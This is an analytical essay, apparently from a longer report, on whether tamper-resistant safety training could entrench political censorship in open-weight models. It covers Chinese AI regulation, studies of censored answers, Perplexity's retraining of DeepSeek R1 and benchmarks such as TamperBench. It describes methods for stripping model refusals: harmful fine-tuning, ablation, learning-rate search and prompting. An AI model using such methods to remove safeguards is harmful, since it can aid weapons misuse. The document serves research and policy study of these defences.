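The argument's conclusion requires only that political rules get some added protection and that somebody uses it, not that durability or importance be equal. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative, since even a very small boost to censorship would make it true.

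### Ball and Hackemann's argument

The fullest published statement of the argument is *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference (LMU Munich, *ICML 2026*, 2026). Alignment is usually defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann point out that this definition leaves open whose intentions and values count, so they call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". In Ball's words, "safety mechanisms designed to prevent misuse can themselves be misused" (LMU Munich, *The other side of AI safety*, 2026). Whoever controls the methods can use them to censor, by making information inaccessible, or to manipulate, by distorting facts and slanting answers.

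Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which developers can impose rules on a model. Developers can filter the training data, train the model further afterwards, or control it while it runs. Run-time controls include filters and system prompts (hidden instructions the model receives before the user's request).

| | Filtering the data | Further training | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
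| Access needed | The original training process | The weights | The running service |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

In this comparison, deeper control takes more resources. *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, an earlier essay by Wang and Göksel, describes much the same three layers and observes that those closer to the user take fewer resources to build and are easier to get around. It defines censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations. Wang and Göksel accept that this makes refusing to give a nerve agent recipe censorship too, and add that censorship isn't always objectionable. Their definition draws attention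 to who controls the model, but it cannot distinguish between the two refusals.

Ball and Hackemann do try to separate them. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, including the freedoms of expression, thought and access to information in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also count it as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A refusal to discuss 4 June clearly fails this test. The nerve agent refusal also limits access to information, so it passes only if that right has limits. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that societies disagree about such limits, for example over hate speech, and present the test as a way to identify clear cases.

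They want alignment research to continue. As reasons, they cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and the help that models without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. They also expect misaligned systems to do more direct damage as those systems act with less human oversight. Their remedies, such as outside auditing and competition between models, would not require stopping the research.

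Ball and Hackemann's paper is about alignment methods in general, so applying it to tamper resistance requires a further inference. They describe rules from further training as persistent, but add that people can train them away. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent that. If it worked on political refusals, a censor could get some of the lasting effect of data filtering without paying to train a model from scratch. The observation that alignment methods can be used for any purpose doesn't establish whether tamper-resistant training would make political refusals durable.

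In *Position* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues give another reason to treat the step separately. They distinguish alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get round them. Tamper resistance fits better with capability control. Hard limits are better suited to rules that rarely change. The chemistry of nerve agents will be much the same in ten years, but a censor's list changes whenever an official falls from favour or a new scandal breaks. A censor can add a name to a server filter the same day, but copies of a model that people have already downloaded keep the old list.

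### Whether censors want refusals that last

Governments and companies want political rules in models. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare thousands of prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them political. They also cite Elon Musk's public efforts to change the political answers of Grok, his company's model. But governments and companies could want such rules without wanting them to survive tampering. Musk's changes apparently went through the system prompt, which a company can rewrite at once.

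Some evidence suggests that demand for lasting refusals is weak in China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing is unlikely to stop open releases for fear that dissidents would use the models. People in China go online through layers of identity checks and surveillance, the rules for hosted AI services are strict, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He mentions "some degree of political discipline built into the weights", but only as one control among several. Beijing has allowed open releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently consider the risk acceptable.

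Webster's account of what officials believe consists of hypotheses he formed partly through conversations with Chinese and international experts. It explains why Beijing hasn't banned open releases, but not whether Beijing would take more durable refusals if they required little effort. A government that tolerates a small risk might still want to reduce it. Beijing's identity checks and server rules don't apply abroad, so the only restrictions that remain there are those trained into the model's weights.

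However, a government that wanted both political control and foreign customers would have to give up some of one for the other. Webster describes what China gains when companies around the world build on its models, and many of those companies choose open weights because they can customize them. A model that lost general ability, as the TAR versions of Llama did, would be less attractive to them.

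Ball and Hackemann discuss one objection to the whole argument, that censors have other means, such as banning foreign models and filtering their own servers. Censors do have these means, but they can combine them with tamper resistance. Tamper resistance raises *T*, the cost of removing a rule from a model, and blocking other models raises *A*, the cost of getting one without the rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader can get a censored answer by removing the refusal from a domestic model for 50 dollars or by reaching a foreign chatbot for 20. He chooses the chatbot. If the government blocks foreign services and raises the cost of reaching one to 5,000 dollars, he removes the refusal from the domestic model for 50 instead. If tamper-resistant training then raises the cost of removal to 50,000 dollars, his cheapest option is the foreign chatbot at 5,000. Blocking alone raises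 his cost from 20 dollars to 50 and training alone leaves it at 20, but the two together raise it to 5,000.

The objection therefore does little to reassure people worried about countries that already block other models. Those countries may also block the sites where people share altered copies. Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face in 2023, according to Ball and Hackemann. A company that protects its model against weapons misuse cannot block access to alternatives.

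Ball and Hackemann also discuss how courts and constitutions may restrain censors. They point to the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act, which restrict manipulative practices and require companies to report on what they do. But such laws depend on the rule of law and on governments' ability to check compliance, even for foreign models, and many countries have no comparable laws. Ball and Hackemann expect the US Constitution to stop the government from imposing censorship, at least legally, but the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model.

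Open weights limit what a court can do in any case. A court can order a developer to publish a version without an unlawful rule, which lowers *A*, but it cannot change the copies already on people's machines.

Wang and Göksel give an example of a rule that nobody would want to last. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI told ChatGPT in its system prompt to refuse general requests about American voting procedures, including registration and voting by mail. OpenAI could delete that instruction at any time. If a developer had trained the same rule into an open-weight model and made it resistant to tampering, the model could have kept refusing these requests in later elections.

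### Whether censors need help to get the method

The code for TAR is public, so a government with enough computing power and skilled staff does not have to invent the method. According to Ball and Hackemann, governments usually lack the means to develop models themselves, so they work through companies, which they can compel by law. The forum post *Alignment to Evil* applies the same point to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It predicts that an authoritarian ruler will choose the goals of such a system once researchers know how to set them, and says that the Chinese government would obviously win any major disagreement with DeepSeek.

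Chinese researchers have also developed a closely related method. Deng, Pang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, published *SOPHON* in April 2024, four months before TAR appeared. Like TAR, SOPHON alternates between training the model to resist simulated fine-tuning and ordinary training that preserves its original abilities. They tested it on models that classify inputs and models that generate images, with seven restricted subjects. In these tests, fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task took about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, or more.

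The defender chooses the restricted subject, and Deng and colleagues expect that choice to follow "well-recognized unethical applications". In their introduction, however, they cite earlier papers and list political images alongside sexually explicit and violent ones as examples of unsafe content. This shows how easily a technical paper can classify political material as unsafe, though it is not evidence that anyone has used SOPHON for political censorship.

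The argument's premise that censors can obtain the method holds even if they build it themselves. People sometimes object that censors could develop it unaided, so safety researchers make no difference. The history of SOPHON supports the claim that censors could do so, but this leaves the argument intact. It weakens the further claim that safety researchers elsewhere are to blame for entrenching censorship.

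Even that claim has some merit, because governments differ in what they can do alone. Deng and colleagues didn't test SOPHON on large language models, and Tamirisa and colleagues had to do considerable work to adapt such methods to these models, including choosing a new loss. A country with strong AI laboratories could probably do this work itself, but a government with few AI researchers would gain more from a published method with working code. Ball and Hackemann also cite reports that Belarus, Iran and Vietnam, among others, have intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own in line with the government's politics.

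### Weighing the harm prevented against the harm enabled

Many people who accept the argument would still reply that a chemical attack is so much worse than a refused history question that the training is worth having. To assess this reply, it helps to work out whom the training affects. Suppose it raises the cost of removing a rule from *T*₀ to *T*₁. It newly locks in the rule only for people whose means *B* satisfy

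min(*T*₀, *A*) ≤ *B* < min(*T*₁, *A*).

Anyone with less than the lower end of the range could not escape the rule before the training, and anyone with more than the upper end still can. If *A* is below *T*₀, both ends of the range equal *A*, so the training affects nobody.

Let *n*_w be the number of people in this range who are seeking a weapon, and *h*_w the expected harm that the training prevents for each of them. Let *n*_c be the number of readers in the corresponding range for a political rule, and *h*_c the harm that each of them suffers. The harm prevented outweighs the harm enabled if

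*n*_w · *h*_w > *n*_c · *h*_c.

The two uses matter equally only if the two sides are about equal, and nothing in the training makes them so. The harm *h*_w could be enormous even if *n*_w is tiny. Most readers in a censored country never try to alter a model, so *n*_c may be small as well, though it includes everyone who would have downloaded someone else's uncensored copy. A simple sum over readers also omits the fact that it is harder for anyone to hold a government to account when the population cannot learn about a massacre.

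The inequality counts against the training when a state blocks foreign models and only some developers adopt strong protection. While another capable open model remains unprotected, *A* is low for the poisoner and *n*_w is close to zero. But *n*_c starts to grow once the state's domestic models are protected, even if foreign ones are not. Strong protection could therefore help the state's censors before it prevents any weapons misuse. Present defences may be too weak for either effect to be large.

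The inequality also leaves out some benefits. Henderson and colleagues warned that regulators might restrict open models altogether if people regularly adapted them for harm. Tamper resistance could make such restrictions less likely, and people who live under censorship benefit from open models they can run privately. In principle, a developer could also use the training against a censor, by making the accurate account of 4 June the preferred reply and a refusal the rejected one. The training would then make the accurate account harder to remove by fine-tuning.

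Writers on AI forums have had a similar dispute about safety research as a whole. *The Alignment Trap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks of AI systems, "controllable by whom, and aligned with whose values?" It argues that methods for controlling AI could help any sufficiently powerful government or company, and suggests that researchers consider keeping their safety work private. Several commenters replied that an AI nobody can control would be worse, because it would take power for itself.

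That reply doesn't carry over to tamper resistance, which protects against people who misuse a model. Without it, models' refusals would remain easy to remove, as they are now, which is a much milder outcome than an AI takeover. Another commenter makes a more useful point here, that different kinds of safety research have quite different effects on the concentration of power. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* supports this by arguing that whether a piece of research does more good than harm depends on the other work and technology around it, and not on the research alone. The range for *B* is a small example, since the same training method can affect nobody or many people depending on which other models they can use.

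### Removable safeguards as "freedom insurance"

Ball and Hackemann discuss, without adopting, the libertarian view that all safeguards should remain removable. Its supporters doubt that developers should decide what adults may ask for, and note that nobody requires Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. They can regard jailbreaks as "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get around internet censorship. Wang and Göksel have some sympathy with this view. They ask whether jailbreaking is a crime or an act of resistance, and call for funding for research on circumventing censorship in language models.

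The view applies even more directly to tampering. A jailbreak may stop working when the developer updates a hosted model, but a person who has removed a refusal from his own copy of a model can keep it. "Insurance" is also a reasonable word, because nobody knows who will control the developers in ten years. Wang and Göksel imagine an American chatbot that declines an urgent question about abortion care because the request is illegal. If users can still remove safeguards, a bad rule that a future government imposes on open models will do less damage.

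But the ability to remove a model's refusals helps the poisoner as well as the historian. It also helps the offenders who already use open models to make sexual images of children. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that these offenders prefer open models because they run offline, with few opportunities to moderate the content. The comparison with VPNs also has limits, because a VPN lets its user read what others have published, while a capable model without refusals can also produce new material and answer follow-up questions when a recipe fails.

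Even if safeguards can't be removed, users have some protection against censorship if they can switch to another model. Most chatbots from outside China will discuss the Tiananmen crackdown of 4 June 1989 but refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, so a historian can get an answer from one of them without that refusal being removed. Ball and Hackemann want to preserve a variety of models partly for this reason. Where a government blocks the alternatives, though, a user who wants an honest answer may have to rely on a domestic model whose censorship has been removed.

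## Political refusals in released models and their removal by others

The Chinese government requires companies to build political rules into the AI services they offer to the public. Several of those companies also publish their models' weights, and people abroad have tried to remove the rules from the models. These models are the best available evidence on how political refusals get into a model and how much work it takes to remove them.

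### What Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, introduced the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in August 2023. The measures require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". According to Ball and Hackemann, the measures ban output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Noels and colleagues note that the measures also ban the promotion of terrorism and violence. The regulation therefore requires both political refusals and refusals that many other countries would recognise as safety refusals.

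TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, provides the technical detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company that registers its service with the authorities is supposed to carry out the tests in this document and submit the results. The document lists 31 safety risks. Its translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, comment that some, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised internationally, while others, such as how to answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to the censored Chinese internet. TC260 also tells companies to watch for the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons.

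A national standard based on this document took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks. It defines these outputs as the original content that comes directly from the model, before any other processing. A company therefore can't comply just by filtering bad answers on its server, and has to put the rules in the model's weights, or at least in the instructions the model runs with.

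The standard suggests doing this with a bank of questions that provoke risky answers and a set of annotated examples for "safety fine-tuning". A reviewer has to approve each example. A company that follows this advice has much of the data it would need for tamper-resistant training, including examples of what to forbid and replies to prefer.

The national standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarises the standard, a company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer; in a test of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

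The regulator reportedly asks for more than the standard requires. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that it makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. That number of refusal prompts is 10 to 20 times the standard's minimum. The report and the standard could both be right, because a regulator can ask for more than a minimum, but the larger figures are second-hand.

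The limit on refusals may encourage soft censorship. If a model has to answer nearly every question about Chinese history and its answers must not contain anything on the list of risks, the obvious solution is to train it to give the official account. This would fit Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions. That finding doesn't show that the standard caused the change. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* says it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models.

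A 90 per cent pass rate is also weak evidence of durability. It applies only to the model the company tests, which could pass even if someone else could remove every political refusal with a few steps of fine-tuning.

### How often models refuse or evade political questions

Noels and colleagues asked models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They compared 14 systems from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia, including Google's Gemini both with its default safety filters and with most of them off. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but these were concentrated on certain people and languages.

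The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about political figures born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about those from elsewhere. With its default filters on, Gemini, an American model, refused most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the refusals were probably not censorship, because the count includes answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

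Soft censorship was harder to measure. The researchers used another language model to record which crimes, rights abuses and achievements each answer mentioned. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 per cent of the models had included. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. However, its answers were also shorter than average, and the models that set the standard for what to include were mostly Western. For crimes, the models reached the 80 per cent threshold on only 9 of 57 figures born in China, too few to support a firm conclusion about Chinese models.

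DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives material censored in China. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1 per cent), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Those 72 topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, which were unrelated to China, produced either result.

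The 11.1 per cent figure is rough. It excludes answers that repeat a word from the topic but omit everything important about it. But a word in the reasoning may just restate the question, so its absence from the answer does not prove that R1 withheld a fact. The researchers used DeepSeek's online service, where a server filter could also have affected the answers.

Qiu and colleagues tried to better identify the missing content by giving R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and comparing its answer with R1's. Words such as "objective", "government" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answer. But V3 comes from the same company and may well have political rules of its own, in which case the comparison would miss whatever both models leave out.

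Taiwan is a harder test case because the right answer is disputed. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, while Taiwan has its own elected government and army. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, did not evade the question, and avoided Chinese government phrases such as "inalienable part". This table gives the number of passes for ten of the models.

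| Model | Country | Passes in Chinese (of 10) | Passes in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
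| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |

A single wrong answer in either language was enough to fail the benchmark, and every model failed except two from OpenAI, including all six Chinese models. The scores are more informative than the pass/fail results. Most of the Chinese models scored much lower than most of the American ones, but the French model scored lower than MiniMax M2, which is Chinese. Qwen3 Max returned error codes for several questions, which suggests a filter on the server as well as rules in the model.

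Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored the answers, so the benchmark measures agreement with one side of the dispute as judged by a participant in it. The paper reports that 15 of the 17 models answered differently in the two languages, but its results table shows different scores for only 12. Ko suspects that Chinese companies deliberately train their models to spread propaganda in English. DeepSeek Chat's scores fit that suspicion, but Kimi's and Qwen 2.5's scores each differed by only one question between languages, and MiniMax did slightly better in English.

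Together, these studies are good evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently from other subjects. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because each study defines censorship differently and most of the models they tested have successors.

### Political pressure outside China

The argument that tamper resistance would entrench censorship applies to any developer or government that wants to control a model's political answers. Ball and Hackemann describe two American cases. In the first, Elon Musk promised to "fix" Grok's answers on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the model's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann also say that Grok was deliberately changed to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa. In the second, the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to bring their models into line with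 its agenda, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

In these cases, a powerful person or government was trying to change a model's political answers, as the argument requires. But the cases mainly involve slanted answers rather than refusals. They would be more relevant here if the same pressure changed the weights of a model that a company then published.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

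The best-known attempt to remove a model's censorship is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained and published. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored. It used these subjects to build a multilingual censorship detector, which collected 40,000 user prompts that had led to censored answers. Perplexity then trained R1 further on such questions paired with factual answers.

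Finding good replies for training R1 1776 was one of the hardest parts, because a reasoning model needs examples that show how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Perplexity has not disclosed exactly where its examples came from, so anyone who uses the model for Chinese history is relying on the company's choice of sources instead of the Chinese government's. Most readers outside China would probably prefer this, but they can't check that choice directly.

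Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges, and reported that it dealt fully with subjects that R1 had censored. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, adds that removing the censorship left the model on par with the original in tests of mathematics and reasoning.

However, the company ran these tests on its own product. The judges measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply, which is a sensible test for refusals, but a fluent answer containing a false claim might pass. There is also some reason to doubt that this sort of retraining is always complete. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rager and colleagues in which refusals that match the Communist Party's positions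 persisted even in "decensored" versions of models.

R1 1776 also shows how one removal can serve many people. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many to retrain on an ordinary laptop. Perplexity did the work once, and the model's Hugging Face page has shown 57,030 downloads in a single month and 11 models that others fine-tuned from it. Most people who wanted R1 without the refusals already depended on somebody with a company's budget to remove them, even though the refusals had no known protection against tampering.

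### False answers that remain

A model that gives the official account of 4 June has no refusal to remove, so Casademunt and colleagues studied false answers instead. They wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. They put all the questions to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and chose the 100 it answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.

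The test covered that model and a smaller Qwen3 model. Another language model compared their answers with more than 1,500 facts the researchers had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and checked with a Google model. The reference facts are therefore claims that two American companies' models agree on. This is a reasonable standard for well-documented events, but it could carry over any mistakes those models share.

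The Qwen3 models answered some of the questions correctly some of the time, which suggests that they had learned the facts and that later training had made accurate answers less likely. The researchers then tried to get more accurate answers by changing the prompt, training the models further, or altering their activations.

Most of these methods helped, and fine-tuning the smaller model on general examples of honesty helped most. Over ten answers to each question, the share of the facts included rose from 26 per cent to 73 per cent after fine-tuning. None of the training examples dealt with the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model's weights. The best prompting methods also worked on three larger models, including a later version of R1 and Qwen3.5.

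Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions that Wang and colleagues used for SEAM, made the answers more truthful, possibly because any further training weakens the censorship, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety refusals. But the source of the training data also mattered, since the Qwen3 models became less honest when the researchers trained them on similar questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model.

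No method eliminated all the false answers. The researchers had chosen questions that tended to produce falsehoods, and they expect that ablation would have largely removed the censorship if they had chosen questions the models always refuse. They did not test this, but it is plausible because refusals coincide with a fairly distinct signal inside the model, whereas a false answer about Xinjiang involves much the same internal activity as any other answer.

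Soft censorship may therefore remain after a model's refusals are removed. A model ablated and published as uncensored could still deny that soldiers killed anyone on 4 June, and a user who doesn't know the history would not notice.

A user could partly guard against false answers by asking the model that produced them to check them. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models to judge their own earlier answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. This check requires no retraining, but the user has to think to ask for it, and a developer could train the model to approve false answers too.

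The refusal version of TAR could in principle protect false answers too, if a censor supplied the official account of 4 June as the preferred reply and an accurate account as the rejected one. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test anything like this, but the Chinese standard limits refusals, which gives a company some reason to protect false answers instead.

### What R1 1776 would have needed

None of these studies reports that a developer has hardened political refusals against tampering. Ordinary fine-tuning made the Qwen3 models answer more truthfully, which suggests that Alibaba had not hardened their refusals. Casademunt and colleagues say the censorship training in these models may be relatively weak.

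Zhejiang University and Ant Group, whose researchers developed SOPHON, both helped to draft TC260's document and the national standard that followed. A regulator who wanted durable refusals would therefore already know institutions with the relevant expertise, though their involvement doesn't show that anyone has used SOPHON on political content.

If DeepSeek had trained R1's political refusals to resist fine-tuning before publishing the model, Perplexity would still have had to identify the 300 subjects, collect the prompts and find accurate replies. The protection would have affected only Perplexity's training of the model.

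Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts, so one pass through 40,000 prompts takes 625 steps. TAR is designed for attacks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and 5,000 steps would be eight passes. If one pass had been enough without the defence, a defence that held for exactly 5,000 steps would have required about eight times as much training. If the protection slowed learning a hundredfold, as in the toy calculation, Perplexity would have needed 62,500 steps, or 100 passes. With so much repetition, the model might have memorised the 40,000 replies without becoming more honest about anything else, so the company would probably have needed more data too.

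Making the refusals eight times as expensive to remove might not have stopped a company that wanted the publicity and the product. A hundredfold increase might have, for a model of R1's size. Even the eightfold cost could have been too high for a university group with a small grant, so the protection would have reduced the number of organisations able to remove the refusals long before it made removal impossible.

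Keeping R1's reasoning intact could have been the harder problem. R1 1776 was attractive because it was as good at mathematics as the original. Fine-tuning a model protected by TAR or SEAM can ruin its general abilities. Perplexity would then have had to repair those abilities after removing the refusals, and it might not have had the training data to do so. At some point, starting from a different model would have taken less work.

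Perplexity could also have left the protected weights unchanged and trained another model on R1's answers to questions unrelated to Chinese politics. The new model would learn from R1's reasoning without starting from its refusals. The evidence on whether censorship carries over is mixed. It did not carry over in the CTGT experiment that Albergotti reported, and Casademunt and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on R1's outputs gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. But Ko cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship does transfer to models trained on its outputs. Leaving out political questions might reduce the transfer, though the new model would probably lose some of R1's ability.

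Someone who only wanted an honest answer about 4 June might have been able to get one by changing the prompt, because tamper resistance does not necessarily stop jailbreaks. Casademunt and colleagues got many more accurate answers from the later version of R1 this way. This would have helped a historian who knew what to try, but it would have been less useful to the thousands of people who downloaded R1 1776 to ask questions in the ordinary way.

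Making R1's refusals tamper-resistant would have had drawbacks for DeepSeek too. R1 has more than 80 times as many weights as the Llama model on which Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR. R1 became famous for coming close to the best American models at a much lower price, so a loss of general ability like the one in those tests could have removed most of the reason to download it.

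## How long protected refusals last today

Tamper-resistant training locks in a refusal only if it raises *T*, the cost of removing the refusal, beyond what people can afford. The inventors of a defence usually report that it raises *T* a great deal, but researchers who try to break other people's defences report much smaller increases.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues built *TamperBench* because researchers had been testing defences with different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. They ran the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence, including the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

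Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless examples, to imitate accidental damage, and one disturbs the model's activations without retraining it. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings. This is closer to what a determined attacker does than testing a single setting, because an attacker who fails can try again.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which another language model reads a harmful request and the answer to it, then judges whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. These judgements combine into a score from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a detailed and persuasive answer. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each model's highest average score was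 between 0.86 and 0.90. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples worked almost as well as the most effective attack, averaging 0.82 across the models compared with 0.84.

The judge assesses whether an answer sounds convincing, but nobody tests whether the chemistry works. A model that had lost most of its abilities could therefore score highly by writing confident nonsense. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent, which would leave it of little use to a criminal.

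The right limit on lost capability depends on the user, though. A historian who wants to know what happened on 4 June could tolerate a model that is worse at mathematics. Harmfulness scores rose when the researchers allowed a loss of 20 per cent, so refusals are probably easier to remove for someone with modest needs. A company that wants to sell the altered model would need a stricter limit.

TamperBench covers only harmful requests, so it gives no figure for political refusals. Developers train both kinds of refusal the same way, which is a reason to expect similar results, but confirming that would require running the same attacks on both.

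### What the added defences achieved

Of the five defended models, TAR showed the clearest effect. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below the undefended Llama model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the loss occurred because the TAR model ignored an instruction to answer with a letter, and a more lenient grader gave it 24 per cent. The limit on how much ability an attack may remove is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker had to preserve only the TAR model's reduced ability.

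TAR looks better under a second scorer, a small model trained to imitate the first judge. This scorer gave TAR an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The size of TAR's benefit therefore depends on the judge, and some of it may reflect worse writing by the TAR model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None of the 21 resulting models withstood all the attacks while staying useful. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score still reached 0.82 or more with every tuned defence.

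Present defences can help a law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts and doesn't notice a few bad examples in its data, but they do little against someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

### Claims of thousands of steps

Casper and colleagues write in their review of the field that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the most durable ones the reviewers know of last several hundred steps.

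Some of this gap may come from measuring in different units. A training step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. But the gap remains when both results are measured in steps. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, TAR held for all 1,000 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied TAR to a slightly newer Llama model and attacked it at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was only 30.7 per cent after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60 per cent after an average of 66 to 126 steps.

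A researcher who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR worked very well, which helps explain how honest inventors can report such optimistic results. An attacker needs only one setting that works and can take as long as he likes to find it.

Counting the fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands can also overstate its durability, because an attacker may be able to get the same result without any training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard, against less compute-intensive methods such as ablation. Safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning remained brittle, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially.

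### Limits in theory and at larger sizes

Better engineering may not close the gap for every family of defences. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved that when an attacker enlarges a model to undo a defence such as SpecDef, the extra resources he needs grow only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Raising the strength from a thousand to a million only roughly doubles those extra resources, so the developer cannot win by strengthening the same defence.

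Removing information, the obvious alternative, doesn't guarantee slow recovery on its own either, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Both proofs rule out certain guarantees, but they don't show that a durable refusal is impossible.

Evidence on larger models is limited. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on two of them, both without added defences. Under one attack that used 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. Ordinary refusals therefore don't seem to become more durable as models grow, at least up to 70 billion weights.

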